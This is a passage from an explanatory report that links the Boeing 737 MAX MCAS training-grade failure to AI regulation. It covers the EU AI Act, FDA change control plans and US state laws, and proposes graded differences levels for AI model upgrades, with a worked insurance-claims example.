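3. The stabiliser pushed the nose down.

The MAX had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

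On 28 October 2018, this happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser. The plane landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention the switches. The next day's crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off.

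### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

Boeing expanded MCAS during development, while the FAA staff who set pilot training continued to rely on an early description of it:

- **June 2013:** A Boeing employee summarised a meeting about the risk that calling MCAS "a new function" would lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it as an extension of an existing system for adjusting the stabiliser.
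- **June 2015:** Boeing told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets the training, that MCAS could operate only in high-speed wind-up turns, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound).
- **30 March 2016:** Senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more authority. Its speed range eventually ran from about Mach 0.2 to 0.8, which includes take-off and landing. Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed.
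- **August 2016:** The evaluation group provisionally chose level B, unaware of the wider speed range.
- **November 2016:** The chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them.
- **November 2016 and January 2017:** The chief technical pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its draft report because it operated outside normal flight.
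- **July 2017:** The FAA published the report, which set level B and did not mention MCAS.

The March 2016 request may have been an honest mistake, because the chief technical pilot seems not to have known about the wider speed range until November. Boeing admitted that he and his colleague deceived the FAA after that. But its admission is not a finding against either man, and a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

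Boeing had disclosed the expansion to the FAA staff who decide whether an aircraft is airworthy, but they and the staff who set training worked in different groups under different managers. Boeing later told the House committee that it had never hidden MCAS from the FAA and had repeatedly called it new. That can be true even though the group responsible for the grade had the wrong description. A review by several aviation authorities, which the committee quotes, found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise.

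### What level B was worth

Boeing had aimed for level B from early in the programme. Its 2013 "ground rules" for the MAX set level B as the maximum. In July 2014 it announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision.

Level D training would have required pilots to travel to a simulator. Airlines would have had to buy simulators, which cost millions of dollars, or rent time on them, and would have lost revenue while their pilots were not flying. MAX simulators were also scarce. Even in January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion ones in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. An airline that already flew the NG therefore had a strong reason to prefer the MAX to a rival aircraft, as long as the grade stayed at B.

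Boeing estimated that simulator training would have cost it $243.6 million, and the Justice Department set the criminal fine at that amount. The estimate assumes full flight simulators. It may overstate the cost of level D, the lowest grade Boeing was trying to avoid, because the current circular also accepts simpler devices at that level.

In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX, $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing would also cover some training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The House committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it would be about $280 million. The two most senior managers of the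 MAX programme said they were largely unaware of the contract. The contract shows how much a higher grade could have cost Boeing, but not that this clause influenced the engineers.

There is better evidence that the training target affected the design. The committee found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a possible safety feature, partly because it might have required simulator training. After certification, Boeing's chief technical pilot persuaded one airline not to require simulator sessions.

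The two managers defended the target on safety grounds. A pilot might fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon, and similar controls reduce the risk of confusing the two aircraft. This is a good reason to make aircraft alike, which the FAA encourages, but it does not justify leaving a remaining difference out of the manual.

The committee and the Justice Department reached different conclusions about how far the problem spread, but they were judging different things. The committee describes pressure for level B throughout the programme. The department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. A company can press its staff hard to achieve a low grade without telling anyone to deceive the regulator.

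### Would simulator training have prevented the crashes?

The Lion Air flight that landed safely shows that pilots could stop MCAS if someone recognised what was happening. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines, told the committee that pilots should have practised with MCAS, including when it failed. Boeing sent airlines a message about MCAS after the first crash, but the second crash happened anyway. This suggests that written information was not enough, although it is unclear how much of it reached the Ethiopian crew.

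Practice might not have been enough either. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA. An airline pilot dealing with several alarms at low altitude could easily have taken longer.

A simulator course would also have needed to include a false activation of MCAS to help. The FAA's tests cover equipment faults, but the board had little reason to test for that one while it believed MCAS operated only in an extreme manoeuvre. With working sensors, its test pilots could have flown the MAX for hours without noticing MCAS.

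MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation were design faults that no training grade could have removed. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, told Congress that regulators should never have approved the original MCAS. A correct grade would probably have improved the pilots' chances, but the aircraft would still have been unsafe. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and the FAA required it later that year.

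### Four causes and the reforms that followed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA wrote parts of its 2025 circular in response. The reforms address some causes of the wrong grade more directly than others:

| Cause | Where the weakness lay | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing withheld MCAS's wider speed range from the training group | Grading, which relied on the manufacturer's description | Manufacturers should tell the board about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command |
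| A low grade was worth hundreds of millions of dollars | Grading, because the manufacturer proposes the levels | Outside airline pilots take part in tests, but the incentive remains |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly | Both design and grading | Manufacturers should justify their assumptions about pilots' reactions, and the tests include airline pilots of varied experience |
| The FAA compared the MAX with a recent relative | Grading | The base aircraft should reveal the total change over the design's lifetime |

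The disclosure reform fits MCAS closely. It covers any software that an aircraft needs for acceptable handling, including how the software works and how it can fail. It rests partly on a federal statute, so it has more force than the rest of the circular. But Boeing's description of MCAS was accurate at first and became wrong when the design changed, so disclosure has to continue until the design is final. The FAA's training staff will ask their airworthiness colleagues for information "if necessary", so someone still has to realise that there is something to ask about.

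Grading can depend heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing still maintained that the MCAS difference did not affect pilots' "knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", which would have exempted the difference from grading. The current circular includes a request for supporting data, which the board can use to challenge such a claim.

The reform on pilots' reactions follows section 115 of the act. For airliners with at least 30 seats, the manufacturer should explain how quickly it expects pilots to respond to a serious failure, and why, unless past operations have already established this. Evidence such as Boeing's ten-second test could contradict the manufacturer's assumption. However, the circular calls for "supporting information" and does not require the manufacturer to hand over every unfavourable result.

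Airline pilots of varied experience should represent ordinary crews better than FAA staff would. Robert Sumwalt, who then chaired the US accident investigation agency, told Congress that training had to suit the "lowest common denominator" among the world's pilots. But varied test pilots would not have revealed the danger of MCAS unless someone had simulated a faulty sensor. The manufacturer also proposes the airline pilots, although the FAA's board can reject them.

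Accumulated change is the weakest explanation for the MCAS failure, because the NG did not have MCAS and an honest comparison between the NG and the MAX would have included it. The choice of base aircraft was still a weakness. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and the head of the programme said that Boeing and the FAA considered the 737 Classic, the NG and the MAX too different for a pilot to fly all three on the same day.

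But the manufacturer still names the base aircraft, and for the 737-10 in 2026 it named the 737-8, which is also a MAX. Comparing the two helps pilots who will move between them, but it cannot show how far the design has moved from older 737s.

The circular does not reduce the financial reward for a low grade, so a lot still depends on how firmly the board questions the manufacturer's proposals. In May 2015, an FAA official named six other MAX systems that might require more than level B, including one the official thought would need a full simulator. The FAA later accepted that Boeing had resolved these concerns. FAA staff were clearly willing to question Boeing, but they could not ask about things they did not know existed.

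It is too early to tell whether the reforms work, because the circular dates only from September 2025 and serious grading errors may take years to appear. The FAA could get earlier evidence by publishing how often its boards raise a manufacturer's proposed level and how often a level later proves too low in service.

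## When the law requires a new assessment after a change

Most laws on changed AI systems set a single threshold, whereas aviation has five grades of difference. If a change crosses the threshold, someone has to repeat an assessment, apply for a new authorisation or publish a report; changes below the threshold create no new duty. Depending on the law, the threshold concerns the system's purpose, its risks, its performance or the computing power used for the change.

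### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model is the provider of the tool, while OpenAI is the provider of the model.

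CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, explains when a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification". It has to meet three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

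A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, vendors of hiring tools and most other listed systems carry out this assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need an outside body to do it. Re-certifying a hiring tool therefore means the vendor checks its own work and documents the result. General EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, also lets the vendor reuse tests on anything the change has not affected.

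The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool seems at least as likely to do so, but the answer is not automatic. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and then varies what happens next:

- The retailer also uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. This is probably a substantial modification.
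- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy.

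Only the first case has a fairly clear answer. For the new model, the answer depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

According to the European Commission, changes to an AI system that is not high-risk have no legal implications in principle. Verint's question-answering service for contact centres, for example, does not appear to be high-risk, so the company could probably replace Claude 3 Haiku without a new assessment under the Act.

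### Changes planned in advance

The definition of substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use also don't count as substantial modifications if the vendor determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation. Replacing one model with another isn't automatic adaptation, so a vendor would have to rely on the general exemption for foreseen changes.

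It is unclear how specific that foresight has to be. A promise to "move to newer models as they appear" should not be enough, because nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan that set out the tests a new model must pass, and the lowest acceptable score for each group of applicants, would be much easier to defend. CERRE notes that vendors can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, since everything later is compared with it.

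A planned change to one system can still cause problems in others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's surgical risk. Its vendor recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a ward alarm from a different vendor sets its thresholds from those scores, and it now receives scores outside the range on which its own vendor validated it. The alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The legal test could miss this because it applies to one system at a time.

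The Act is also unclear about live testing. It exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. If a vendor runs an A/B test that sends some applicants through a new version of its hiring tool, CERRE thinks this could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the vendor might need to complete a new assessment first. The Act has a separate route for testing high-risk systems on real people, which requires a registered plan and informed consent.

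### When the EU rules start to apply

Nobody has to repeat a conformity assessment under these rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Under Recital 177 of the AI Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so it is just as unclear whether a new underlying model counts.

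This uncertainty matters for anyone who rents a model. The exemption rewards vendors for leaving old systems unchanged, but the provider may retire a closed model too soon for them to do that. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months after its snapshot date. A hiring tool that went on sale in mid-2027 with a similar model would probably need a replacement model before the end of 2028. If that replacement counts as a significant design change, the vendor's exemption will last only as long as the provider keeps the original model available.

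### Who takes on the duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A system's purpose can change without any technical change to the original system. CERRE explains that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that filters and ranks CVs. It is less clear whether this applies if the company's staff only use the chat system to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

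The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

The amendments also added suppliers of AI models to the companies that must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help the provider needs. A vendor could use this agreement to insist on notice before a model changes, but the Act doesn't expressly require such notice. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications.

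A moving alias makes responsibility especially hard to assign. A model provider that points an alias to a new snapshot may change a hiring tool it has never heard of. Read literally, Article 25 might make the model provider responsible, as a third party that has modified a high-risk system. The vendor seems more likely to remain responsible, because it chose the alias and can test the whole tool. But the vendor may not know that the model has changed, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that others may be unable to tell which system the original assessment covered.

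### Changes to general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. All providers must document their models, though the requirements are lighter for open-source ones. Providers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power as an indicative test of whether it does. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a fixed amount, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's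 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for its own modification.

This threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, interprets a provider's later changes to its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so they never create a new one. On this reading, all the updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o under one name would concern the same model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that when another company's fine-tuning stays below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that the modified model complies, so its documentation could become outdated with nobody responsible for correcting it.

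The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, requires signatories to update a model's documentation when they release a new version and to keep the earlier documentation for ten years after the model's release. For models with systemic risk, they must also write a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

A signatory must revise that report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the justification has been materially weakened, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. If it makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the revised report before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. These requirements concern severe dangers such as help with biological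 weapons, so an upgrade that reordered a retailer's shortlist would not normally require a new report.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. Manufacturers of most AI medical devices ordinarily need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

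The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining the software to reduce false alarms or adapting it to a new scanner. The manufacturer also explains whether the change will happen automatically and whether every device will receive it. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and they should be few and specific enough to test.
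2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. If a new version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it.
3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change. It weighs the benefits against the risks, including bias, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do in combination.

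A change that does not fit the plan goes back to the ordinary rules.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to help medical staff without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart. The authorisation included a plan for future modifications, nearly three years before Congress wrote this procedure into law. The manufacturer, Caption Health, developed its own algorithms, so it could decide when to change them and test the new version first.

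A manufacturer that builds on another company's language model has less control. It could pin a snapshot, list the move to a successor as a planned change, and switch only if the successor passed the tests. The three-part structure doesn't rule this out, but it would be hard to describe a future model as specifically as the FDA wants, because the manufacturer can't know what the model will be trained on, how it will behave by default or what it will refuse. Using an alias would defeat the plan, since the new model would reach patients before anyone had run the tests.

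Retirement creates a further problem. The FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer whose update fails can normally keep the old version. If the device uses a rented model, that option ends when the model is retired. If no successor has passed by then, the manufacturer would have to withdraw the device or seek authorisation for a different solution. Open weights or a contract for continued access would avoid this, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask about them before authorising the plan.

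### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

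The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Each company therefore chooses its own threshold, although outsiders can compare its conduct with its framework. If a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

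New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and both require transparency reports for new and substantially modified frontier models. Neither law gives a precise test for what counts as "substantially modified".

Neither law requires anyone to test a deployment. A report on whether a new model could help someone build a weapon is useful to the public, but the vendor of a hiring tool can't learn from it whether the tool's rankings have changed.

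### Would a routine upgrade cross the threshold?

Suppose a provider upgrades the model behind a hiring tool, while the tool's prompts, purpose and users stay the same. The FDA's rules don't apply to hiring, so the FDA row covers a medical device undergoing the same change.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Does the upgrade trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, purpose | A change in what the system is for | No |
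| EU AI Act, compliance | An unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements | Possibly, once the rules apply, if accuracy, robustness or bias changes |
| EU guidelines on modified models | Another company uses over a third of the original training compute | No, because the vendor has trained nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | The case for accepting a model's systemic risks weakens materially | Possibly, but only the model provider has to act |
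| FDA rules | A change outside the plan could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Quite possibly |
| California and New York | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes for a new frontier model, unclear for a smaller update, and only the model's developer has to act |

Only the EU's compliance test and the FDA's rules depend on how the upgrade affects the deployment itself. Both are hard to apply unless the vendor knows about the upgrade and has compared the two versions.

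### Fixed triggers or judgement

With a fixed trigger, engineers know before release whether a change requires a new assessment, and the same rule applies to every company. A fixed trigger also limits self-serving judgement, because a vendor that decides whether its own update needs an expensive reassessment has an obvious reason to conclude that it doesn't. Boeing similarly maintained that MCAS made no difference to pilots.

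The computing power used in training is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Anthropic made Claude Code worse at programming by changing its system prompt, which involved no training. A threshold based on performance would be more relevant, but a total score can hide negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), and no single threshold would suit both a hiring tool and software that advises on anaesthetics. Judgement can allow for such differences, but two vendors may then reach opposite conclusions about the same upgrade.

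CERRE recommends that the EU combine general criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. It wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, and suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and a lenient approach to routine updates would suit them. The periodic check would still constrain vendors, who could otherwise change a system completely in steps that each looked minor.

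The FDA's plan seems the most promising arrangement because the manufacturer and the regulator decide what matters for a particular device, and set fixed limits, before either knows how the next version will score. This makes a bad result harder to explain away. Preparing such a plan takes too much work for a product like a chatbot that suggests recipes. The plan also depends on the manufacturer being able to refuse an update, and many companies that rent their models can do that only until the provider shuts down the old version.

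## Applying graded differences to AI model upgrades

A company that replaces the AI model inside a working product has much the same problem as an airline that adds a new version of a familiar aircraft. No published proposal seems to apply pilots' differences levels to this problem, although a search in December 2026 found several similar ones. The scheme below is a suggestion that nobody has adopted, and the insurer in the worked example is fictional.

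### The nearest published proposals

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) already compares model updates with the certification of modified aircraft. Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wingtips, needs a supplemental type certificate to show that the whole aircraft is still safe. Minor changes need less scrutiny than major ones, and the same could apply to models. The comparison covers the aircraft's safety but not what pilots have to relearn.

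Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, come closest to a graded scheme. They propose three triggers, with illustrative thresholds:

- A large shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, leads to a full re-evaluation.
- Measurable drift in replies to a large set of prompts leads to updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt or a classifier leads to a logged disclosure within a fixed time.

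For robots and other AI-controlled machines, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a few targeted tests after a minor change and a renewed evaluation after a change to core behaviour or physical authority. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that telling users about every change would overload them, and propose thresholds that depend on the user's role. None of these proposals appears to follow aviation in grading user training separately from testing.

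### Who plays which part

| Aviation | AI upgrade |
|---|---|
| Base aircraft and candidate aircraft | Base version and candidate version |
| Manufacturer | Provider |
| Airline, with its own fleet and routes | Deployment, with its own tools and tasks |
| Pilots, who have to adapt | Users and prompts, which have to adapt |
| Flight Standardization Board | Nobody at present |

A prompt written for the old version of a model reflects its author's experience with that version, much as a pilot's habits come from flying a familiar aircraft. A prompt can't notice a problem and adjust, as a pilot can. But a deployer can run the same prompt on thousands of cases overnight, while an aviation board may have only eight test pilots.

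The base version should normally be the one people use now, because their habits come from it. The deployer should also occasionally compare the candidate with the version it originally approved. If each of five upgrades breaks 3% of the cases that still worked, and later versions fix none of them, about 14% of the cases that originally worked will be broken by the end, even though no single upgrade looked alarming.

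The candidate version has to be the exact configuration that will go live, just as the FAA expects test aircraft to be equivalent to production aircraft. A grade for one snapshot doesn't carry over to an alias, because the provider can later point the alias at another version.

### The provider's differences table

The provider knows what it changed, and it can compare two versions on far more prompts than most customers can. For each upgrade that it supports, it would publish a table with one row per difference. Each row would give:

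- the behaviour that changed and when it changes
- how the provider measured it, with which settings and on how many cases
- what changes for someone who moves back to the old version
- any remedy, such as a setting or an extra line in the prompt.

In a useful row, the provider might report that on 1,000 tasks with a necessary fact missing, the base version asked for the fact 71% of the time and the candidate 38%. When the candidate didn't ask, it usually stated an assumption instead. An entry that read only "improved autonomy" wouldn't help. The provider would also list the areas where it looked for differences and found none, and mark the rest "not evaluated", because customers might otherwise assume that a missing row means nothing changed.

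Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this in their migration guides. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers and found that eight kept public release notes or a changelog, but only three or four documented behaviour changes for each version (their text and scoring code give different numbers).

A provider would have to compare the two versions' replies and report what it found, because a list of intended changes could miss most of the effects. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned models for particular subjects and policies, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside the area they had declared in advance.

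Usama and Qadir also have the developer publish a hash of the declared area before training. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file, so the developer can't redraw the area afterwards to fit whatever changed. This would suit a narrow update. For a new generation of models, an honest declaration would cover almost everything, so it would tell customers very little.

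Each deployer then grades the rows that affect its use. A version that asks fewer questions may be welcome in a brainstorming tool but dangerous in an insurance office, so the provider can't set one grade for everyone. The FAA uses separate tables for design differences, such as a new audio system, and for manoeuvres, such as a normal take-off. For AI, the provider can fill in the design table, but the deployer has to work out the equivalent of the manoeuvres table because it knows which tasks its people do.

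### Five levels for AI upgrades

| Level | User training | Deployment check |
|---|---|---|
| A | Users read a written notice | No test before the switch; the next routine evaluation covers the difference |
| B | A lesson or guided tour explains the difference, and users answer a few questions | A short fixed set of cases on the affected feature |
| C | Users practise the affected task on prepared cases | Tests of the affected function, with a pass mark for each important group of cases |
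| D | Users rehearse the whole workflow, then work under supervision | A trial of the whole workflow under realistic conditions, then supervised live use |
| E | Users take a full course, as for a new system | Full re-certification |

The deployer sets the two letters separately and writes the training letter first. For example, B/C means a guided explanation for users (B) and tests of the affected function (C).

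In aviation, the second letter sets how pilots prove that they have learned a difference, because the FAA certifies the aircraft separately. For a model upgrade, it sets the deployment check, which has to test the model, prompts and software together because nobody has certified a language model for a particular insurer's claims. Any test of the users comes under the first letter.

The first letter depends on how much people have to do differently, and the second on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to catch it. Grading these separately avoids the weakness that ACT ARC found in aviation's level A. A difference that is easy to learn but harmful if forgotten would be graded A/C here.

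Level E is for upgrades that undermine the reasons for the original approval. For example, the model might gain the power to act without human consent, or tests might show that the old evidence no longer applies. If the law requires a new assessment, the deployer must carry it out whatever the grade.

As in aviation, the overall grade is the highest letter in each column. The deployer should also count how many differences affect the same task, because six small changes to one task may call for a rehearsal even if a notice would be enough for each one alone.

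A level A notice can be short, but it has to reach people in a form they can use. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways information about an update fails: nobody recorded it, the user can't get it in time, or it is too technical to help. ELB Learning's *Roleplay's AI Model Versions* is a good example of a notice that avoids these failures. The company's software lets people practise conversations with AI characters. Exercises still on the January 2026 version move to a newer one on 8 December, five weeks before the old version retires, and the notice explains what changes for learners and authors. It also mentions that a copy of any exercise uses the newest version, which an author might not expect.

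The same software also scores the learners. A change to the scoring would need a level C check rather than just a notice, because someone could perform equally well in November and in December and get different scores.

### Testing old habits first

Before testing, the deployer fixes the pass marks. It also runs the base version twice on the same cases to see how much the answers vary by themselves. Then it can adapt aviation's T1, T2 and T3:

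1. **T1: old prompts, untrained users.** The deployer runs the candidate on logged cases with the existing prompts and software. A few current users also do ordinary work with it. They know that they are taking part in a test, but not what has changed. If the results stay within the limits for every important group of cases, level A or B is enough.
2. **T2: harder cases, still without training.** Users work through difficult cases with the base version and then similar ones with the candidate. Observers record which errors the users accept, how often they have to correct the model and how long they take. A pass means that the old habits are a sound starting point, so the upgrade can stay at level D or below. A failure points to level E.
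3. **T3: adapted prompts, trained users.** The deployer rewrites the prompts where necessary, trains a different group of users and tests both on fresh cases. They then go through the whole workflow, including faults such as an unreadable file. A pass confirms the level and the training. Repeated failure leads to level E.

The order matters because a deployer that rewrote its prompts first could not tell whether good results came from the similarity of the two versions or from its engineers' rewriting. Casey and colleagues tried Verint's old prompt first and learned that it needed little change.

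T2 needs an exception that aviation doesn't have, because a prompt is much easier to change than a pilot's habits. If the candidate fails only because it adds a sentence that the deployer's software can't read, the deployer should fix the software and go on to T3. Failures by users count in full, as do failures that no new prompt can fix.

One question to a business application can also involve several requests to a model. *AI Assurance* (2026) lists a safety check, a classification of the user's intent, a rewritten query, the answer and its formatting, and recommends re-validating each one when the model changes. The answers could improve while the classification gets worse. If a language model grades the tests, the deployer should keep that model fixed during the comparison, since Yu and colleagues found that upgrading a judge model can change many of its verdicts.

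The supervised use at level D also has a counterpart in aviation, "supervised line flying", which FAA boards can recommend. A qualified pilot gains experience of a new system while supervised by a check airman, a company pilot qualified to assess others.

### An insurance claims assistant

Suppose an insurer's AI assistant reads each claim file and recommends paying the claim, refusing it or asking the customer for missing documents. One of 40 claims handlers approves or changes the recommendation, and software then sends the payment or a letter. The assistant processes 500 claims a day.

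When the provider releases a new version, the insurer reruns 2,000 logged claims with the existing prompts. It already knows the right outcome for each claim.

| Claims | Number | Old version right | New version right | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents missing | 300 | 240 | 180 | 70 | 10 |
| All others | 1,700 | 1,480 | 1,610 | 20 | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,720 | 1,790 | 90 | 160 |

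Overall accuracy rises from 86.0% to 89.5%, but 70 of the 90 negative flips are in claims with missing documents, where accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Among claims the old version got right, the new version gets 29% of those with missing documents wrong, compared with only 1.4% of the rest.

Of the remaining 20 negative flips, 12 are in claims with foreign bills. The other eight show no pattern and may be due to chance, since two runs of the old version also differ in about eight cases.

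The provider's table helps to explain the 70. The old version usually asked for a missing repair estimate, whereas the new one tends to judge the likely cost from photographs and recommend payment. The insurer grades each row for its own use:

| Provider's entry | Effect on claims work | Training | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later knowledge cutoff | None, because the assistant uses only the claim file and the policy | None | None |
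| Replies about a fifth shorter | Handlers see shorter summaries | A | A |
| Writes "1,250" instead of "1250" | Payment software may misread amounts | None | B |
| Leaves foreign currency unconverted unless asked | Handlers must notice the currency, and a mistake changes the payment | A | C |
| Reads handwriting more accurately | Handlers no longer need to retype most handwritten amounts | B | C |
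| Assumes missing facts more often | The assistant may settle claims that lack documents | C | D |
| Can carry out several actions without confirmation | None while the insurer leaves this switched off | None | None |

The overall grade is C/D. The handlers need practice because they have stopped checking whether files are complete, which the old version did for them. The deployment needs a trial of the whole workflow because a wrong recommendation now leads to a payment instead of a letter. Switching on the ability in the last row would make the upgrade E/E, since the insurer approved the assistant on the understanding that a person would make each decision.

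The tests support these grades. The insurer had decided that no important group of claims could get more than three points worse, so a fall of 20 points fails T1. For T2, eight untrained handlers each receive three files in which the assistant wrongly recommends payment despite a missing document. They approve 9 of the 24, which passes T2 because the insurer had set the limit for level E at half, but is far too many for live use.

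For T3, the insurer tells the assistant to list the required documents before it recommends anything, and to convert all foreign amounts. On 300 fresh claims with missing documents, the new version gets 249 right and the old one 238, with 12 negative flips. Eight other handlers, who have practised on prepared files, approve 2 of 24 wrong recommendations. With so few decisions, the true approval rate for wrong recommendations could still be as high as 27%. The insurer therefore has a second handler review every claim with missing documents for the first two weeks.

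Without these steps, at 500 claims a day, the upgraded assistant would have made about 17 wrong recommendations a day on claims with missing documents that the old version would have got right. If the handlers had approved the same share as in T2, six or seven of these would have led to wrong payments.

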